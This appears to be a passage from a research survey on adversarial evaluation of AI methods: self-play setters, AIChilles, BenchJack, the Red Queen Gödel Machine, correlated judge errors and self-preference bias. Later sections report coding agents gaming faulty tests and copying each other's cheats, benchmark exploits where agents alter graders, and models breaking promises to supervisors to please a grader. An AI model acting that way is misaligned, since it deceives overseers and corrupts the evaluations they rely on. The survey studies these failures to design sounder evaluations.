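### Language models that set their own problems

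Recent AI research has repeated much of this history. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems such as R-Zero, in which one language model sets problems at the edge of another's ability and both train on the results, without human-written tasks. These systems are meant to train models, not to check claims, but the model that sets the problems has the same incentives as a benchmark builder.

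*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what keeps such a system stable. A model wrote short Python programs, then tried to predict what they would print. As setter, it received a reward equal to the share of its predictions that were wrong. In some runs, a *gate* admitted only programs that ran and printed the same output when run again.

All three reward schemes tried with the gate were stable, and the model's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. In all four schemes tried without it, accuracy collapsed to below 1%. This happened even when the solver's reward was based on the programs' true output, because the setter filled the training data with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays numbers.

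Pu and colleagues then repeated the runs in a tiny programming language where every program has one definite result. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for true answers no longer collapsed, but they did not improve either. As with Hillis's lists, the task itself kept out invalid tests. Solvers rewarded only for giving consistent answers still collapsed. In Python, these solvers collapsed faster when the setter had access to the true answers, because it then wrote clean, simple programs that the solver could easily answer consistently. Making one side more accurate can therefore make things worse if the other side's reward doesn't depend on the truth.

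When the gate let through even 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward for self-agreement and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems fell only when the gate let through a much larger share, so organisers who watched only final scores would have noticed the problem late.

This is good evidence that organisers of an adversarial split should work on rejecting invalid tests before they refine the rewards. Rejecting them will be harder than it was for Pu and colleagues, because a computer can check that a program prints the same thing twice but not that a question is fair.

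A setter can pass a gate with problems that are valid but useless. Bailey and colleagues worked in Lean, where a computer checks every proof, and measured progress on a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. When they rewarded the setter only for difficulty, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, over 80% of its problems required a proof that at least one of several things was true, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but it did not prove more of the targets.

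To prevent this, they multiplied the setter's reward by a score from a third model, the Guide, which rated each problem's clarity and relevance to an unsolved target. They estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That 1.6-point benefit is small, since they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Tying the problems to the targets mattered more. When the setter saw no unsolved targets and had no Guide, its problems were hard, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training.

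Bailey and colleagues also tried a setter that never learned. This avoided the drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter produced, much as methods saturate a fixed benchmark.

Setters have even less to guide them in open-ended subjects, where no program can check an answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes setters drifting towards tidy, familiar tasks and swinging between trivial problems and ones that are far too hard.

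*CompassPlay* (2026) ties the setter to trusted problems more directly. For each new problem, it calculates how training on a correct solution would change the solver's parameters. It rewards the setter if that change points in a similar direction to the one produced by a fixed set of outside problems with known solutions, so a convoluted problem that teaches nothing useful should earn little. In the coding version, the setter never sees the outside problems.

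A benchmark builder similarly rewarded for tests that resemble a trusted collection of failures would produce relevant tests. But it would have little reason to look for new kinds of failure. Before Anthropic's April experiment, no such collection would have included a method that solved maths problems by counting answers.

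## Experiments that run both sides together

In 2026 several teams built systems in which one AI improves a program while another looks for faults in the program or grades it. None of them has every part of an adversarial split. The closest is AIChilles, from June 2026, in which an agent searches for cases where an AI-written program does worse than the human-written program it was meant to replace.

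### Where does the new program lose?

*AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that manage computer systems, for example by deciding which machine should handle which job. An AI had produced each program by repeatedly revising a human-written one to raise its score on a fixed set of workloads. Each workload was a set of jobs and machines to manage.

The 30 programs were the highest-scoring program from each combination of five tasks, three hill-climbing systems and two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

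AIChilles runs the human program P and the AI-evolved program P′ on the same workload. It measures the quality of each result (q for P and q′ for P′), the running time (t and t′) and the peak memory (m and m′). P′ has a weakness if at least one valid workload meets any of these conditions:

- **Correctness:** P′ crashes or returns an invalid result, and P does not.
- **Time:** t′ > Fₜ × t
- **Memory:** m′ > Fₘ × m
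- **Quality:** q′ < q

The user chooses the factors Fₜ and Fₘ. If Fₜ is 2 and the human program takes two seconds, an evolved program that takes three seconds passes and one that takes five seconds fails.

The searcher can't win with an impossible workload, because a workload only counts if the human program can handle it. To determine which workloads are valid, AIChilles extracts the adjustable quantities from the task's scoring code, and an agent works out their limits. For example, no single model can be larger than a chip's memory. The system checks these limits by running the human program on sample workloads, and revises them if the program fails. The searcher also doesn't write the scoring code or the reference program, so it can't rely on a secret convention.

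A separate agent searches for each type of weakness. When Zhou and colleagues used a single agent, it found one way to crash a program and then kept producing variations of it. The search also favours workloads that change how often each line of the evolved program runs, since these are more likely to reveal a different fault.

AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in quality.

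### The model-placement case

One of the five tasks is to place language models on a cluster of graphics chips. Each chip needs spare memory for the text its models are processing, so the benchmark defines the pressure on a chip as the demand from its models divided by the memory left over. A chip with 30 units of demand and 20 gigabytes free has a pressure of 1.5. A program scores well if the highest pressure on any chip, averaged over the test cases, is low.

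The human-written program, which has 45 lines, sorts the models by demand and puts each on the chip that currently has the lowest pressure. OpenEvolve, one of the hill-climbing systems, turned this into a 66-line program, and another system, Engram, into a 456-line one. Both new programs improved on the original's benchmark score.

Both were also slower. For each model, the human program checks every chip once, while OpenEvolve's program compares every chip with all the others. With 50 models and 8 chips, the human program takes 400 steps and OpenEvolve's takes about 3,200. With 100 chips, the counts are 5,000 and about 500,000. A real service has to recalculate the placement whenever demand shifts, and a slow program leaves it running on an outdated placement.

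OpenEvolve's program could also produce worse placements than the human program on workloads with many small, busy models. It multiplies each model's demand by its size to decide which to place first, which suited the benchmark's workloads but delays small, busy models. Engram's program tries many swaps between chips but keeps a swap only if it helps immediately, so it can get stuck on a placement that needs two changes to improve.

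In another task, the program has to copy a model's busiest experts, which are parts of the model, so that several chips can share their work. The human-written program adds one copy at a time and then recalculates which expert is busiest. One evolved program saved time by adding copies in batches of 20, but it crashed when a model had only eight experts. Even when it ran, it could balance the work badly, because the busiest expert may change after each copy.

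### How much does one bad workload matter?

The 49 weaknesses don't show that the evolved programs are worse overall, because a single bad workload counts as a weakness no matter how many others the evolved program wins.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for weaknesses by drawing workloads at random for six hours, and by three other methods with the same time limit, but found no quality weaknesses. This is good evidence that an adversarial search finds weaknesses a random sample misses. It also suggests that quality weaknesses are rare, at least among randomly drawn workloads. Running-time weaknesses are more worrying because many get worse as a system grows.

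On the model-placement task, the search cost about $9 in model use and reached its final list of weaknesses within half an hour.

### When the searcher joins the loop

Zhou and colleagues next added the searcher to AdaEvolve, the third hill-climbing system, running on Claude Opus 4.6. They first tried only warning the model about the four types of weakness, but the resulting programs still had weaknesses of every type.

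They then had AIChilles search for 100 iterations after every new candidate program. If it found a weakness, the candidate's score fell by 100 and the model received the workload that had exposed the fault. In the final programs, AIChilles found no weaknesses, but most of the benchmark gains had shrunk:

| Task | Human program | Evolved | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on chips | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
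| Ordering database transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Reordering tables to reuse stored results | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Balancing experts across chips | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Copying data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The gain fell from about 20% to nothing in model placement and from about 50% to 3.9% in database transactions. But expert balancing improved, perhaps because the failing workloads gave the model useful information, though one run isn't enough to show this.

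The smaller gains don't prove that the original ones were false. A 100-point penalty for any weakness rules out programs that are slower but produce much better results, a trade some users would accept. A program identical to the human one can never have a weakness, so a strict penalty pushes the search back towards the human program. In an adversarial split, the organisers would have to decide in advance how much extra time or memory a given gain is worth.

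The clean final result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AIChilles both guided the search and inspected the winners, and a different checker might still find faults in them.

*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) uses a fixed set of adversarial tests instead of a searcher that responds to each candidate. It instructs a "blue team" agent to improve a system's accuracy on that set without reading the "red team" files. Held-out tests check that the system hasn't become worse at other things. The blue team decides when to run those tests, though an independent evaluator would be safer.

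### Repairing a benchmark under attack

The same kind of contest can improve a benchmark. BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues built to look for ways of exploiting benchmarks, found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. On nine of the ten, it could get a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. Nobody needs an answer key to recognise this as a failure of the benchmark, because an agent that has done no work should score zero.

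Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and let BenchJack attack it again. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds on those four brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

The other six had faults in their basic design. In some, the agent being tested and the program grading it run in the same process, so the agent could alter the grader's results. A patch can block one exploit, but separating the two requires a redesign. Organisers of an adversarial split should therefore set up the separation between the method and the grader themselves, and let the benchmark builder change only the tasks.

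The figure of under 10% applies to benchmarks chosen because the first repairs had worked, so it is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. Repairs can also make a grader reject honest work, which organisers could check by rerunning the reference solutions after each round.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

AIChilles and BenchJack can rely on a computer to recognise a failure. For work such as scientific papers, the evaluator is an AI that may be wrong. A fixed evaluator also limits the search, because an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", as Alex Iacob told the University of Cambridge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the evaluator as well as the agent. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Red Queen version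 replaces the proof with tests.

The system keeps an archive of workspaces. In the version for scientific papers, each workspace contains a writer, a reviewer and an agent that edits the code of both. The search runs in stages called *epochs*:

1. The system freezes one reviewer for the whole epoch, and that reviewer judges every writer's papers.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new reviewers. The system scores them on an anchor, in this case real papers that people had accepted or rejected.
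3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the frozen one only if it has a higher score on the anchor. A tie keeps the old one.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. Otherwise, a writer that had pleased a lenient reviewer would keep an unfair lead. The papers themselves remain, and the new reviewer can grade them again.
5. The AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers get credit for rejecting them.

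The comparison in the third step allows for luck by using a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers on the anchor. A new reviewer that got 9 out of 10 right would score about 0.64, so it would not replace an old one that got 85 out of 100 right and would score about 0.78.

### What the anchor guarantees

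Let Q be a reviewer's true accuracy on the whole anchor. If the system measured Q exactly, every replacement would raise it. If it measures Q with an error of at most η, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The factor of two arises because the system may overestimate the new reviewer by η and underestimate the old one by η. With an error of up to 3 points, a 79% accurate reviewer could replace an 85% accurate one, but a reviewer less than 79% accurate could not.

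This guarantee covers only the anchor, not how well a reviewer judges the work that the search produces. On a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, where reviewers judged *patches* (proposed changes to a program), the anchor score of the reviewer in use rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements. Yet every reviewer before the last still accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests.

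The last reviewer, which scored 0.48, was much stricter. On patches that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, but only 47% of the good ones, down from 89%.

The pool includes every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted, and each acceptance is counted as a mistake, although nobody has checked whether those papers were bad. With the pool, half of a reviewer's score comes from recognising papers that people accepted, a quarter from recognising papers that people rejected, and a quarter from rejecting the pool. A reviewer scores 0.5 whether it accepts everything or rejects everything, so it gains nothing from either strategy. But it can still gain by being harsh on AI-written papers in particular.

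The reviewer selected with the pool accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates, about 30%, which removed the bias in favour of AI writing. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from a search without the pool. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody knows whether they were.

### Coding and paper-writing results

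Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a search that used the same kind of agents but kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, the best coder from the Red Queen search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from the fixed search passed 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, they passed 119 tasks (71.7%) and 116 tasks (69.9%), respectively. Both differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

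The evolving reviewer probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result as a judge, because the search found its best coder while the reviewers were still accepting nearly every patch. It more likely helped through shared code. Of the accepted code changes, 83% either affected code that both roles used or changed both roles, so an edit meant to improve the reviewer could also help the coder.

The difference in paper writing was much larger. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. They accepted 21.8% of the papers from the fixed search and 38.8%, or 1.78 times as many, from a Red Queen search of similar cost. A longer Red Queen search raised this to 40.5%, or 1.86 times as many.

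One of the four judges came from the Red Queen search itself, but the advantage remains without it, at about 42% against 26%. However, the judges disagreed widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 5%. No human expert read any of the papers, so the result shows that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether the papers contain better science.

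Leaving out the system's own judge made more difference for mathematical proofs. On Olympiad problems, the best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the Red Queen grader on the panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

There is better evidence that a fixed AI judge becomes less useful over time. In a run that never replaced its reviewer, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Fresh topics wouldn't have fixed this saturation, because the writer had learned what the reviewer would accept.

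Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits how good an evaluator can become. A reviewer trained to match past decisions on papers will also learn the errors in those decisions.

### Lean proofs on a benchmark that gets harder

Mathematical proofs avoid this problem when a computer can check them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, had agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems in Lean. The benchmark changed only in difficulty, and the Lean checker alone determined whether a proof was right.

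The benchmark always had 76 theorems, drawn from an existing collection with three levels of difficulty. After each generation, if the best agent had solved more than 30% of the theorems, fixed rules replaced up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. Each replacement came from the next level up if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the theorems at the old theorem's level, and from the same level otherwise.

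To compare scores across versions, the system ran the best agent on both the old and new benchmarks. If its score fell from 40% to 32%, the system multiplied later scores by 40/32, or 1.25. By the end of the run, the multiplier had reached 3.17. Relying on a single agent is risky because any peculiarity in its results affects every later score.

After 15 generations, the researchers tested selected agents on 244 theorems that the search had never used. The starting agent solved 12.7%. The best agent from the search on the changing benchmark solved 45.1%, while the best from a search on a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%.

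This comparison favours the changing benchmark, because the researchers tested nine agents from that search and only two from the other. Chance differences between runs may also explain much of the gap. An agent from the second generation of the changing benchmark had already solved 38.9%, when the benchmark had become only about 11% harder by the study's own measure. Each search was run only once, and Li and colleagues note that they can't estimate the variation between runs.

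### Improving the evaluator without outside answers

In *Verify by Doing* (November 2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues tried to improve both sides with no anchor. An *actor* carries out an office task, such as updating customer records, and an *evaluator* checks the result. The evaluator can open the files and records to see what changed, so it doesn't have to rely on the actor's account. Its findings lead to new instructions for both sides.

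The system adopts a new evaluator only if a fixed AI reviewer prefers its report to the current evaluator's report on the same attempts, regardless of which one the reviewer reads first. It adopts a new actor only if that actor's own fresh attempt is judged the best. This prevents a new actor from getting credit for an old attempt that a better evaluator picks out.

On 600 office tasks, a single attempt succeeded 22.3% of the time. Choosing the best of six attempts with a fixed evaluator raised this to 31.2%, and Verify by Doing reached 37.0%, also with six attempts. A search with access to the benchmark's real scores reached 42.6%. The Red Queen method reached 33.7%, but Lin and colleagues had adapted it to work without its anchor, so this isn't a fair test of the original.

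The most useful result for an adversarial split comes from a test in which the initial and improved evaluators chose from the same six attempts by the actors on each task. The improved evaluator picked a successful attempt on 35.8% of tasks, compared with 31.2% for the initial one. An evaluator can therefore get better at recognising good work without being given outside answers.

But nothing outside the system corrects an error that all its parts share. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected a failed attempt. The actor, evaluator and reviewer all ran on the same model, and Lin and colleagues warn that all three may misread evidence in the same way.

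### How close is any of this to an adversarial split?

The experiments differ in what decides whether a result is right, whether one side gains when the other fails, and what they used as a comparison:

| System | Source of truth | Opposed sides? | Fixed alternative tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIChilles | The human program on the same workload | Yes | Random workloads, for finding faults only |
| BenchJack | An agent that does no work should score zero | Yes | None |
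| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Human labels and software tests | Only through the pool | Fixed evaluators at similar search cost |
| Lean proof agents | The Lean checker | No | Fixed benchmark for as many generations |
| Verify by Doing | None during the search | No | Fixed evaluator with as many attempts |

Both systems with opposed sides have a source of truth that neither side can dispute. The other systems show that changing the evaluation can help a search, but a reviewer rewarded for matching human decisions has no particular incentive to look for a writer's hidden faults. In the Red Queen system, the same agent even edits both sides.

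None of the experiments compared opposed sides with a good hidden test given equal resources. The Red Queen comparison with fixed evaluators comes closest, but its two sides were mostly not opposed. AIChilles leaves open whether opposed sides do better than a good fixed test. Of the 49 weaknesses it reports, 36 were in running time or memory, and only two of the five benchmarks counted running time in their scores. A fixed test with limits on both, and some larger workloads, might have caught many of the same faults.

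Researchers could test this cheaply with the AIChilles loop. They could run the hill-climbing search twice with the same budget and the same limits on time and memory. One run would check each candidate against 100 adversarial workloads, and the other would use as many hidden random workloads as the same money buys. The researchers would then test both winning programs on fresh random workloads and on workloads found by a searcher that neither run had used. If the program from the random-workload run did as well as the other on both sets, the adversarial searcher would not be worth its cost for this kind of program.

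## How the two sides could collude or share blind spots

In AIChilles, a computer settles every dispute by running both programs on the same workload. Many claims about AI methods can't be settled this way, so the outcome depends on whether one AI notices what another got wrong. A false claim can get through because both sides unintentionally make the same mistake, or because both benefit from easy tests, even without any agreement between them. Deliberate coordination is possible in principle wherever two AIs can recognise each other and meet repeatedly, so organisers should plan for it before an example appears. Most of the evidence concerns shared mistakes. The best evidence on easy tests comes from human behaviour, and recent experiments show how AI agents pick up habits that would make both problems worse.

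### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of false claims. They could be two benchmark builders, or the method generator's own checks followed by a builder's tests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims. If each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two evaluators each miss 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so adding the second evaluator reduces undetected false claims from 20% to 12%. With a correlation of 1, the second evaluator catches no false claims that the first misses.

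A similar formula shows how much a larger panel is worth. The votes of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

One simple measure of shared blind spots is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated this for 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Models guessing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but these matched about 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

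*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. In a separate test, nine AI judges marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, since a judge is likely to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. The link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for each model's real accuracy.

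Recent models' errors are also highly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Faulty answer keys could explain a good part of that figure. When the official answer for a pair is wrong, good judges will agree on the right answer, and this will be counted as a shared error. Suppose that 4% of the official answers were wrong and that the judges made independent mistakes on 4% of the remaining pairs. Their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.49 without any shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong answers to the key barely changed the correlation among weaker judges,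 but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Wrong answers in the key have a much larger effect on the correlation when judges are wrong on only about 8%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, and in at least one case they agreed because the test was flawed.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides better evidence of a real shared bias. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. People disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the 51 are debatable. But in about half of the 51, the models wrongly called the pair a contradiction, although contradictions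 made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. Random errors in the human majority answers would be unlikely to push every model in the same direction.

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the best single judge matched or beat the full panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

### Do judges favour their own work?

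A language model that marks benchmark answers may favour the ones it wrote itself. Researchers disagree about how common this bias is, partly because it is hard to measure. A model may also pick its own answer because that answer is better, or because the question is too hard for it and it is guessing.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge that prefers its own answer is favouring it or guessing. They took questions the judge had answered badly and measured how often it preferred its own bad answer to a better one, then repeated the test with another model's bad answer in place of the judge's. On average, the two rates were close. Uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, although a smaller bias remained for some models.

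The direction of self-preference bias also varies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. The judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

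Hiding the authors' names is easy but may not remove the bias, since the medical judges were about as biased without names as with them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no right answer and found no self-preference when the source of a choice was hidden. But the judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to choices labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted even with a detailed marking scheme and was stronger when a judge recognised its own output.

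For automated research, AI reviewers' general preference for AI work may matter more than a model's preference for its own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers favoured AI-written papers whichever model did the reviewing. When people compared 15 pairs of papers on which the scores differed most, they chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. Fifteen extreme pairs are weak evidence about ordinary papers, but Iacob and colleagues also found such a bias in their reviewers, and removed it by rewarding the reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers.

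When the same judge scores both the old and the new method, a fixed bias mostly cancels out, unless the new method makes a model's answers more like the judge's own. For example, a Claude judge could score a training recipe too highly if the recipe uses answers written by a Claude model. The organisers should therefore choose a judge from outside the model family that supplied the training data, and check some of its scores against human ones.

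### A common interest in easy tests

Chatbot Arena is a large public leaderboard where the makers of the test and the makers of the models it ranks could both gain from weak rules. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these votes and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

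Singh and colleagues tested how much a company could gain by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. They first entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so the higher-scoring copy gained those places by luck. The researchers then entered two different late versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

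Companies with more model versions on the Arena also received more of its visitors' requests, which they could use for training. In a separate experiment, a model trained partly on Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% for a version trained without that data.

These problems could arise without a conspiracy. Singh and colleagues think some of them may have built up gradually through a series of concessions to large companies. A leaderboard is more useful to the public if it includes the best-known models, and the companies that make those models want high scores. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

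Two problems with the Arena would recur in a contest between AIs. Method generators can make many private attempts and report the best, unless the organisers record every attempt. A generator that often faces the same builder will also collect many of that builder's tests, and can learn the builder's habits instead of the ability it claims to improve.

AI agents don't depend on sales or visitors, so the commercial motive wouldn't recur by itself, but people could easily reintroduce it. Suppose one company trains both sides and judges the project by how many new methods it publishes. If that number affects how the company trains or selects its benchmark builders, they will benefit when claims pass. This would be worse than the low standard that can develop in ordinary coevolution, where the two sides remain opponents but have no reason to try harder tests.

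### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

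Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. When that file contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When it contained only honest work, 4% did.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the file, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents cheated. The record of rejected cheats still showed them how to get past the test. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

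The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning still cheated. When the cheat had already been accepted, 82% still cheated.

These figures come mostly from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from a single kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other settings may rank the models differently. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents, even from small open models to stronger closed ones. Vaid notes that in those experiments Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

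Vaid's experiments show a risk in the archive that an adversarial split would build up. If the archive holds every trick that builders have caught, complete with code, the next generation of method generators could learn from it how to cheat. The experiments don't show a method generator corrupting a benchmark builder, because all of Vaid's agents were teammates. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading. Until someone tries this, organisers could give method generators the used tests but keep the failed methods private.

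Starting each round with new agents should also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Training that makes a model side with its grader

A related problem can arise in training, where an automated process called a *grader* scores the model's work. A model that learns to do whatever its grader rewards will look honest as long as the grader rewards honesty.

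Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

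The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found the same pattern with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models more often sided with the grader against users and leaders. How they handled conflicts between users and leaders, with no grader involved, changed comparatively little. On two of the four main coding tests, the trend was weaker and the evidence mixed. Models with full safety training may also behave differently.

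In an adversarial split, the benchmark builder's tests grade the method generator, and a separate judge must decide whether those tests were fair. If the organisers train both sides on the judge's verdicts, both will learn to produce what the judge approves. This training gives the builder no incentive to expose faults the judge would miss, and gives the generator no incentive to avoid them. The two sides could therefore both learn to exploit the judge's blind spots without communicating. To prevent this, the organisers should regularly check the judge against measured results or human labels, and base both sides' rewards more on those results than on the judge's opinion.

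### Different models and different information

Using different model families, the most obvious remedy for shared errors, helps less than one would expect. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

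A weaker evaluator can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose a leading model misses 20% of false claims, and the organisers can add either another leading model that also misses 20% or a small model that misses 40%. If the two leading models' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of false claims will be missed by both. If the small model's misses have a correlation of 0.07 with the first model's, that figure falls to about 9.4%.

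This works only if one evaluator's discovery is enough. In a vote, weak judges can make the result less accurate than strong judges would reach alone. On the 400 pairs, a mixed panel of eleven judges had more independent information than the three leading models alone, but it was right 91.5% of the time and they were right 93.3% of the time. A benchmark builder doesn't need a majority, because if it finds a test that a method fails, others can run the test and confirm the failure.

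Pooling discoveries does help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped all of them. Instead, seven in a hundred did, and in each case Litvak had deleted something from the paper, such as a statement that the authors had reported every measure. An AI benchmark builder may have similar trouble noticing an experiment that a method generator left out, which is another reason to take the number of training runs from the computing service.

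Giving evaluators different information may reduce shared blind spots more than changing the model does. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with planted errors. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 46.7% of the false citations, and no other system found more than 26.7%. On machine-learning papers this advantage disappeared, perhaps because the models already knew the literature.

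### Keeping the two sides apart

Cutting off communication between the two sides addresses copying, and Vaid's experiments partly test this. Almost no agents cheated when the shared file was empty and they weren't told that passing the visible tests meant acceptance. But isolation can't prevent shared errors, because two models with similar training will make many of the same mistakes without communicating.

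Separate rewards address the two sides' common interest. The benchmark builder should earn rewards for confirmed faults and the method generator for measured gains, and neither should earn any just because a claim is published. The PAIRED maze experiments used opposed rewards, but they measured how well agents learned to solve mazes, so they provide little evidence about collusion.

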